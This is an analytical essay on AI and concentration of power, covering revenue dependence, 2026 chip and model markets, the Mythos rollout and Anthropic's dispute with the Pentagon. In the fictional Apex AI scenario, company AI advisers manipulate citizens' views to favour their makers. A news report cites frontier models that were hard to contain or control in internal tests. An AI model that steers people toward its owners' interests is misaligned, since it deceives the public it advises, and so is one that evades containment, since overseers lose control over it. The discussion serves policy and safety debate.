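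They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In the example above, owners' income provides two-thirds of revenue after the change, which is close to the Saudi figure. Revenue sources are a useful measure of how exposed a government is, but Norway shows that they can't predict how it will behave.

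Oil states differ enormously. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each came under a long-ruling autocrat. Both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the oil money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

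Eibl and Hertog think that what rulers do with oil money depends on the threats they see to their own survival. If that is right, the optimistic reading of Oman is weaker, because a ruler who shares oil money to prevent a revolt might not share it if machines could put the revolt down.

Norway is a better reason for optimism. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and Drago and Laine attribute this success to the strong democracy and honest civil service Norway had before it found oil. Scholars disagree about how much harm oil does elsewhere. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe hundreds of books and articles, many of which link oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies and civil conflict. Menaldo argues that the problem is instead an "institutions curse". In his account, badly governed countries fall back on minerals because they fail to build modern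 economies, and people then blame oil for the harm done by bad government.

If Menaldo is right, a well-governed country has much less to fear from AI revenue than the oil comparison suggests. But even Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. No country has tested whether good institutions survive once the state hardly needs its people. Drago said on the Limitless Podcast that governments and companies would lose their incentive to care about regular people, but that this did not guarantee they would stop caring.

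The comparison with oil states also doesn't settle who would be in charge. Many oil states control their own oil, so the money strengthens the ruler. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to collect the rents themselves, by selling AI to every other business. A government could still tax or break up those companies, since their data centres are on land it controls. Hadshar worries that it wouldn't want to, because by then it would depend on their success and mostly cater to them.

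### Growing past everyone else

One company or country might become so rich that it no longer needed to influence governments. Around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and Hadshar suggests that a similar share could eventually pay for AI labour. A developer with a monopoly on the best AI might collect a large part of that money.

If this developer already had half the world's output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have 99% of world output after about 20 years. Hadshar lists conditions that make this route look unlikely. The developer would have to start with more than half of world output, while today no country has more than a quarter. It would have to give up some of the benefits of trade and stop its technology from spreading to others. It would also have to not worry about setting a precedent that its own factions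 could later follow. Hadshar also considers a race to claim resources in space, where the first to arrive might be able to keep everyone else out, but is unsure that arriving first would bring any lasting advantage.

### Who would notice?

Most people would lose from this concentration of power, so they have a reason to stop it. Hadshar's fictional story about the company Apex AI shows how they might fail. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, which together would control 60% of the computing power that American AI uses. Economic models from the council that oversees AI predict that blocking the merger would lead to collapse and let China overtake the United States. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers, most of which come from one of the two companies. The advisers argue persuasively that the merger is good for the country, and the president's proposal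 quietly fails.

Someone at Apex might have trained the advisers to do this. But the bias could also arise because nobody checked whether a company's training methods made its models favour the company. Secrecy and speed would make this worse. If AI changes the economy faster than people can follow, those with the best AI may be the only ones who understand what is happening. They could also pay for lobbying on a new scale, with a campaign designed for each member of Congress.

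Kulveit and colleagues think that culture could drift in a harmful direction without anyone lobbying for it. Societies slowly learned to be wary of spam and online radicalisation, but AI could produce subtler versions faster than people learn to recognise them. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. One that AI systems spread would not depend on its followers' survival.

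Hadshar calls this the least well-studied of the mechanisms and says human defences against persuasion may already be quite good. In the Apex story, the trick works only because two companies supply almost all the advice. A citizen using a third company's adviser or an open-weight model might have received a different answer.

### Rule by a few, or by no one

Hadshar, Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and colleagues all start with human labour losing its value, but they differ on who ends up in charge. In Hadshar's version, a few people make all the important decisions. Drago and Laine also expect the winners to be human, "at least for a while".

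Kulveit and colleagues think the winners could lose control too. An executive who reviews every decision runs a slower company than a rival who lets AI decide. Generals and investors face the same pressure, so more and more decisions pass to AI systems that nobody can follow. The owners might keep legal title to everything and still have no real influence over what their companies do. In their account, this could happen without any AI scheming or disobeying, or anyone being especially greedy.

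Drago and Laine want technology that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, AI systems that serve individual users, and better defences against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to centralise control. These measures would help against a small group of owners but would do less about the problem in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because a billion people with their own AI could all be under pressure to let it decide for them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

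Hadshar doesn't see a sharp line between the two outcomes, since many futures would include some of both. A few owners could well grow very powerful and later lose control too.

### Why power might stay spread out

Competition is the most familiar protection. If several companies sell similar AI, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, and the benefits go to customers. Hadshar thinks the number of frontier companies could even grow, if progress came to depend less on enormous training runs and more on the computing power a model uses to answer. Everyone would then have access to increasingly smart models, which could narrow differences in ability between people.

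Cheap AI would make it hard for one developer to collect rent from the whole economy. It would also weaken the comparison with oil, because profits would be spread across thousands of businesses instead of going to a few AI companies. But it wouldn't protect wages, because the cheaper AI becomes, the less an employer needs to pay a person for the same work. Competition among developers could therefore prevent a monopoly and still leave most income with people who own capital.

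Adoption could also be slow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote in their first tests. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything without escaping human institutions.

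Slow adoption gives voters time to respond, and Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would help keep any one group from getting too far ahead. They also say that existing institutions need serious reform to cope. But even with slow adoption, income could still shift gradually from wages to capital. Adoption is also uneven. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt AI and a hedge fund takes ten weeks, power could move towards the hedge fund in the meantime.

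People would also fight back. Voters can tax the owners of AI, and Hadshar notes that the electorate, the media and civil society all have power that they will try hard to keep. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards disaster and nobody organises against it. Jedlička thinks that people will react to what they expect AI to do long before it does it, much as customers who fear that a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. These reactions could slow AI development or change its direction.

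This is a good criticism of any story in which nobody protests, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask directly why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that each defence depends on the others. People might use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profits on changing policy and public opinion, which would bring them more profit. Jedlička is right that this reply leaves out the money and votes on the other side. But a political struggle over AI could also concentrate power, because a frightened government could use the unrest as a reason to take control of AI for itself.

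### Could people still undo it?

Whether these routes lead to a catastrophe depends on whether the people who lose out can later reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides a gradual loss of power into steps: people hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence over them, and then lose every realistic way of getting that influence back. Evidence for the early steps is not evidence for the last one, and a society that has failed to recover for a long time might still do so.

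People can stay in control without approving every decision, but they need to find out what is wrong in time and have a practical way to stop it. An organisation can have every right to switch off its AI and still be unable to do so in practice, because it has no other way to keep hospitals and power stations running.

By this test, the shift from wages to capital isn't enough by itself. A legislature that can tax owners at 15% can also tax them at 57.5%, and if the economy grows, it may not need a rate nearly that high. Those who expect the change to be permanent have to explain why voters would never raise the tax. Peaceful redistribution has been rare, which makes a higher tax less likely but doesn't show that voters would lose the power to impose it.

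In a dictatorship, dependence on AI revenue comes closer to being enough to concentrate power on its own. The people have no fair elections, so they rely on the ruler needing their work or fearing their anger. An automated economy and army could remove both protections. In a democracy, citizens could still vote out a government that neglected them, wherever its money came from. Hadshar doubts that control of information could produce extreme concentration without help from the other forces.

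Together, the routes explain why each of the usual ways of removing a bad government might stop working. If most people rely on AI advice that favours the AI's owners, voting may fail, and strikes and uprisings would have as little force as they would after an AI-enabled coup. But this requires AI to replace nearly all human work, including physical work and the work of the security forces, and trustworthy advice to become unavailable. Kapoor and colleagues expect models to be widely available, which would make the second condition much harder to meet.

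*Gradual Disempowerment* also passes, because it explains why people could not use politics to repair the economy or the economy to repair politics. Its weakest point is the claim that competition will eventually displace everyone who resists. A country can impose the same rule on all its companies, as it does with a minimum wage, so that none of them loses to a domestic rival by obeying. Foreign competition would remain, but a large, rich country might accept slower growth for decades before it fell seriously behind. If the competition were military, the country might have much less time.

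People would also still have most of their present power early in this process. They could pass a law now that automatically raised taxes on capital whenever labour's share of income fell. But the clearest warning might come late. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. Workers in that economy would be getting raises during the years when their votes and strikes would be most effective.

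## How concentrated is control of advanced AI in 2026?

One company sells most of the world's specialised AI chips, and five others own most of the computing power. The market for models is more competitive, because three developers keep overtaking each other and open-weight models follow a few months behind. But since April 2026, AI companies and the US government have also been deciding who may use the strongest models, which market figures barely reflect.

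### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate doesn't cover every chip, so the true share could be slightly different. The market for AI chips is even more concentrated than their ownership, and Gambacorta and Shreeti put Nvidia's share of it above 90%.

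A company can use chips without owning them. Virtually all the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic belongs to their cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google owns many chips that its AI researchers can't use, because it divides its supply among Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly interested in owning computing power, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. That would make Anthropic less dependent on rented machines, though it would still be buying from a competitor.

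In May 2026 Epoch AI found that most AI computing power probably did not go to the leading developers. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power was growing faster than the world total, and the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years. After that, they could keep growing at the same rate only if the world built chips faster. Capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

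Cost keeps most would-be developers from building frontier models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would exceed $1 billion by 2027. Few companies can afford that. The cloud giants can do so more easily than most, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Matching last year's best model takes far less money.

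### A number for concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A market of five firms with 20% each scores 5 × 20² = 2,000. A market of three equal firms scores 3,333, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so if one of five firms has 60% and the others have 10% each, the score doubles to 4,000. Under 2023 guidelines from American competition authorities, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

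The concentration score for AI depends on which market we choose. Nvidia's share alone gives AI chips a score of more than 8,100. We have only the combined share of the five largest owners of computing power. If they owned equal shares, each would have 14.2%, and together they would contribute about 1,000 points. The real score for computing power must be higher, because their shares are unequal and other owners add to it, but it is probably far below the score for AI chips.

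The market for models falls in between. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares give a concentration score of 2,770, and the remaining 12% can add at most 144. The estimate is a year old and leaves out consumers, among whom OpenAI has been much stronger, so it shows roughly how concentrated the market is and not who leads it now.

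The index also doesn't measure how much firms depend on each other. If five equal model developers rented their chips from the same company, the market for models would still score 2,000, even though the chip owner could put any of them out of business. The index doesn't measure turnover either. Menlo estimates that OpenAI had half of business spending in 2023 and lost almost half of that share in two years. A market whose leader can lose share that fast is more competitive than one with the same score where nothing has changed for decades.

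A bigger problem for measuring control is that the index uses sales, so a model that its developer never sells has no market share, even if it is the most capable in the world.

### Close rivals and free models

The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. Many more developers make open-weight models, though most users choose only a few of these models.

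Among the closed models, the lead changes often. On 28 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that Google had taken first place on the firm's index of general ability. Three weeks later the firm ranked Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon was roughly as good a coding agent as Fable 5.2, at about half the cost per task, according to the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. A developer that charged monopoly prices in this market would lose customers quickly.

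Open-weight models limit prices further, because many companies can run the same model and compete to sell access to it. To measure how far behind they are, researchers find the date on which a closed model first did as well as the best open-weight model does now. Published estimates range from three to seven months:

| Estimate | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
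| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis's scores to calculate the newest figure, which is for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. China's lead in open-weight models spreads capability across countries, since the leading closed models are American, but it also means that a user who wants the best open-weight model has to rely on a Chinese developer for the next one.

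Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a range for how far open-weight models trail closed ones because the gap depended on the length of the task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February. On longer exercises, in which a model must work through a simulated network, it matched only a closed model from the previous November. AISI's earlier tests had found a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up in cybersecurity. In general capability, however, the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and the following spring, according to *The Epoch Brief*. The differences are small and the methods vary, so there is no clear trend.

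A model several months behind the leading ones can still do a great deal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October test in which GLM 5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The result suggests that a few companies do not have a monopoly on dangerous capabilities, but that wider access is also a reason for concern.

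### Who was allowed to use Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to sell it to the public. It gave access to the partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar capabilities before long and wanted defenders to fix their software first.

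Independent testing suggests the model was a real advance. AISI counted it among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. But AISI said the same of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it also tested in April, so Anthropic's lead may have been short.

By early June, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company had briefed officials before the first release and worked with the government on the expansion, but it ran the programme and announced who could join. So for about nine weeks, a private company decided which banks, software firms and public bodies could use one of the best hacking tools to check their own systems.

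On 12 June the government took over much of that decision when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic argued that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and did so that evening. It described the order as an "export controls directive" based on national security authorities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not published the order, so outsiders couldn't check the reasons or legal basis for it.

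Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5. The word "trusted" in the title of The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) comes from the terms of that release. OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The strictest limits were temporary, and by November Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model to the public.

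Anthropic owned Mythos throughout. It chose the users in April, and in June a single letter from the government was enough to cut them all off, including American companies the order wasn't aimed at. The order was a check on a company with a powerful product, but it also let a few officials decide, without a public explanation, who could use it.

Developers have held models back before. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse, then published it. But after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the leading companies mostly built their best models to sell them widely. Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 was another exception. Only selected users could try Carbon when it took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking, nine points above Google's previous model.

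### Models that never leave the company

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

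"Far more powerful" is an unquantified claim, and few outsiders can test the models. But if Axios is right, the rankings and the estimates of the open-weight gap compare products that the companies have already surpassed.

The published gap between closed and open-weight models can understate a company's lead when it is based on release dates. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research and starts selling it in July. An open-weight model matches it in October. The release dates are three months apart, but the company had used its model for nine months before anyone could download one as good. By October, the company may also have finished a better model.

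Suppose instead that the company decides in July not to sell the model. The best closed model on the market is then an older one, and the open-weight model might catch up with it by August. The published gap shrinks because the company has withheld its newer model. If companies begin to keep their best models for themselves, competition could look closer to outsiders while the companies pull further ahead of the public.

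Benchmarks also don't measure how companies use their models. Internal versions have looser safety restrictions, which matters most for dangerous work such as hacking. And if two companies have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies has a large advantage.

The hidden lead may still not be large, since open-weight developers also have unreleased models, and a model in testing may be unreliable or too expensive to use much. If every leading company holds back its models for about six months, the published ranking still shows fairly well which of them is ahead, but it would be a much worse guide to how far they are ahead of everyone else. As automated research speeds up, a six-month delay could matter more than it does now.

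### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, fought over who could set limits on military AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives a detailed account, most of which neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once the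 department was running it.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

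On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite". He also said the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

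Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that the president and the American people would decide, "not unelected tech executives".

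The department justified the designation with a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In court the government retreated from the claim that the company had secret access to models already in use. Michael had a better point about a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department there that it would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a company in the middle of an operation. But Michael was still negotiating the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, when he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

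The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. The courts reached opposite conclusions:

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on sabotage of defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First decision | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
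| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier, but that it couldn't ban Anthropic from the whole government and threaten its private customers based on a thin record.

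The appeals court deferred much more to the department. It refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority decided that the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute were enough evidence that Claude might be unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

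On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever the statute allows, Henderson's distinction seems right to me about the risk, because a supplier that openly refuses two uses is easier to plan around than one that might secretly sabotage its product. But Hegseth's objection about unelected executives doesn't depend on sabotage. If an army relied on one company's AI for everything, that company's terms of service could limit what an elected government does in a war, and voters could not remove the people who wrote those terms.

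In practice, Anthropic had little power to restrain the government. Executives can do so only if the government cannot easily replace their companies' technology, and Hegseth had told Amodei in person that the department could. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the February deadline. In June, Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, MeriTalk reported.

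Anthropic's lead in one capability gave it more leverage over the government than its contract had, because only Anthropic had what the government wanted. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and according to news reports the National Security Agency began using the model.

### What market shares leave out

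The figures indicate fairly clearly that Nvidia has a great deal of market power and that the large cloud companies have enough to decide which developers can grow. Model developers have less. The enormous cost of staying at the frontier keeps newcomers out, but a developer that raises its prices still faces two or three close rivals, as well as open-weight models that will probably match its current product within a year.

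The five largest owners of AI computing power compete with each other, which is useful for customers. Political power is a different matter, because all five are American companies. If the US government gave them the same order, they would for that purpose act as one owner with 71% of the world's AI computing power, and a concentration score calculated on that basis would be above 5,000.

Competition between model developers can make it easier for a government to get what it wants. A single supplier could have insisted on its limits because the Pentagon would have had no alternative. With several suppliers, the Pentagon needed only one that would accept its terms. A low concentration score is therefore weak evidence that anyone would refuse an unlawful or oppressive order. A monopoly would not necessarily be safer, since a monopolist could also abandon its limits or impose them on a government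 for its own benefit.

To judge political power, we would need to know who can use the best unreleased models and how far ahead those models are. We would also need to know who can change the models' instructions, and whether a court or legislature could stop those people in time. In 2026, courts restrained the government in one case and deferred to it in the other. Market data would not have predicted either result. Five developers with equal market shares would have a concentration score of 2,000 whether they had all refused the Pentagon's terms or all signed.

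## Who called the warnings doomerism, and which warnings did they mean?

Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun and David Sacks, three prominent critics of AI doomers, have all warned that a few companies or officials could end up controlling AI. They used the word *doomer* mainly for people who expect AI to escape human control or kill everyone. Andreessen also used it for people who feared mass unemployment or wanted to stop AI from producing hate speech, and Sacks used it for people who expected one AI to leave every rival behind.

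### Andreessen's several kinds of doomer

Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) on 6 June 2023, a week after the Statement on AI Risk appeared. In it he answered five warnings about AI: that it will kill us all, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He accepted only the last warning, and thought criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with it.

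He called extinction "the first and original AI doomer risk", people who worried about hate speech and misinformation another "kind of doomer", and those who expected mass unemployment "automation-kills-jobs doomers". These groups don't share a theory, since someone can believe that AI will take most jobs and also that it will never disobey anyone.

Andreessen's main reply to the extinction warning was that it rests on a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it no more has goals than a toaster does. If he is right, AI will not turn against humanity. But people who warn about concentration already assume that humans control AI. They worry about which humans, because an army of machines with no goals of their own would be very useful to someone plotting to seize power.

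He also warned about concentration. He wrote that AI "is highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world" and that a small group of "partisan social engineers" was trying to decide what it may say. He also feared that AI companies would use the panic to get protection from competitors. The next month he said on a podcast that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel", as Fortune (2023) reported. He proposed letting large companies, start-ups and open-source developers compete without special rules.

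### LeCun, and a calmer Huang

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was already calling fears of extinction "preposterous" that June, according to Fortune (2023). In April he had written that people were alarmed only because of the myth of a "hard take-off", the idea that humanity is doomed the minute somebody switches on a superintelligent system.

In the autumn LeCun turned to the question of who would control AI. On 29 October 2023, just before a British summit on AI safety, the physicist Max Tegmark told him that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that the lobbyists were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. DailyAI, which collected the posts, also quotes LeCun telling Hinton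 two days later that Hinton and Bengio were doing this "inadvertently". According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, LeCun said the real disaster would be a few corporations taking control of AI, and this kept him up at night.

LeCun connected doomerism to the concentration of AI power most bluntly in *The Doomer's Delusion*, an undated post that lists eleven satirical steps. Muffett reproduces it in *It's nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*. The first step is that AI is likely to kill us all, and the second is that it must therefore "be monopolized by a small number of companies" under tight regulation. Later steps include a ban on open-source AI and a campaign to frighten the public. LeCun thus uses "doomer" to mean someone whose fears would lead to concentrated power.

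Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, seemed unworried. When a writer for *The New Yorker* raised the fear in 2023 that humanity would soon be obsolete, he compared AI to a microwave oven and said that all it did was process data. But at a public event he said that no AI should be able to learn without a human involved. Neither remark is about who controls AI, though his view on that would have been worth hearing because Nvidia is the dominant chip company.

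### From Sacks's post to the United Nations

David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that competition among models was spreading power. The blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the post in full under the title *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

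That November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", Fortune (2025) reported. By this he meant a billion-dollar network paid for by rich supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. According to Bove (2026), in January 2026 he equated calls for stronger safety measures with abandoning the race for AI dominance.

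The argument intensified sharply in September 2026. Researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off new demands for reform, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for regulation and pacing. Sacks called the panic a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The same day, the conservative commentator David Strom called the alarm a bid to create an industry cartel (Strom, 2026, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*).

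President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing of AI", citing a new UN scientific report on the chance of catastrophic harm. Trump also said that the people who had predicted death from global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all" (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Reporters did not quote him using the word *doomer*, but he was plainly dismissing the people that word describes.

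Trump also said of AI that "we have to be careful" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). The two company leaders were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight he had rejected (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

Critics of corporate power also objected to the extinction warnings. Two days after the speech, the technology writer Brian Merchant (2026) complained in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that the narrative left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He published the piece alongside an excerpt from the book *Against Tech Oligarchy*, so he was evidently concerned about concentrated power.

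| Speaker and date | Words used | Warning aimed at | Speaker's own view of concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | "They are paid to be doomers" | Extinction; elsewhere in the essay, also harmful output and lost jobs | Feared a cartel of AI companies with government protection |
| LeCun, October 2023 | "giving ammunition to those who are lobbying for a ban" | Extinction | Thought control by a few companies was the real disaster |
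| Huang, November 2023 | "no different than how microwaves work" | Human obsolescence | Gave none in this remark |
| Sacks, August 2025 | "The Doomer narratives were wrong" | One self-improving AI that outruns all others | Feared "a marriage of corporate and state power" |
| Strom, September 2026 | "AI Doomerism hype" | Rogue AI | Feared the concentration of wealth and "rule-writing power" |
| Trump, September 2026 | "the very same people" | Extinction and robot attacks | Rejected international control and wanted America to win |

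Trump's position differs from the others. He said that whoever masters AI first wins, which comes close to the safety researchers' warning that a lead in AI could be decisive, but he sees that possibility as a reason to hurry.

### Sacks's case that nobody was running away

Sacks made a testable argument that if a self-improving AI had begun to pull away from its rivals, companies could not keep overtaking each other. In August 2025 they were still overtaking each other. The leading models had similar benchmark scores, and some were better at coding and others at mathematics.

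He concluded from this that a government that wanted to use AI for censorship would find it harder to work through several strong companies than through one. Five major American companies were competing at the frontier, and open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. He also quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many combinations of people and AI instead of a single dominant system.

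Sixteen months later, the description of the market still looks accurate. Developers were overtaking each other in autumn 2026, and the best open-weight models trailed the best public closed ones by a few months. Anyone who expected a single company to have a lead that others couldn't close by then was wrong.

Some evidence suggests that partial automation of research does not produce a runaway leader, which supports Sacks's argument. AI already does part of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic. If only one company had gained this help, its lead might have grown quickly, but several seem to have gained it at about the same time.

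But the theory is that the leader pulls away when AI can do the research, and nobody had such an AI in August 2025. Overtaking shows that the race has not reached this stage, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if it did. Sacks's comparison also left out unreleased models, so it might have missed the start of a runaway lead.

The political conclusion has held up less well. Competition from other strong companies did not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, and it made Anthropic easier to replace when the company refused the Pentagon's terms. Customers who lost access to Anthropic's models were better protected, because they could switch to another company's.

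Sacks had hedged, writing that the race "is highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. With those sentences included, his post is a reasonable report on the state of competition. It is a much weaker refutation of warnings about later years, and it doesn't address how power could become concentrated without one company pulling far ahead, for example if a president bought obedient robot soldiers from any of five equally good companies.

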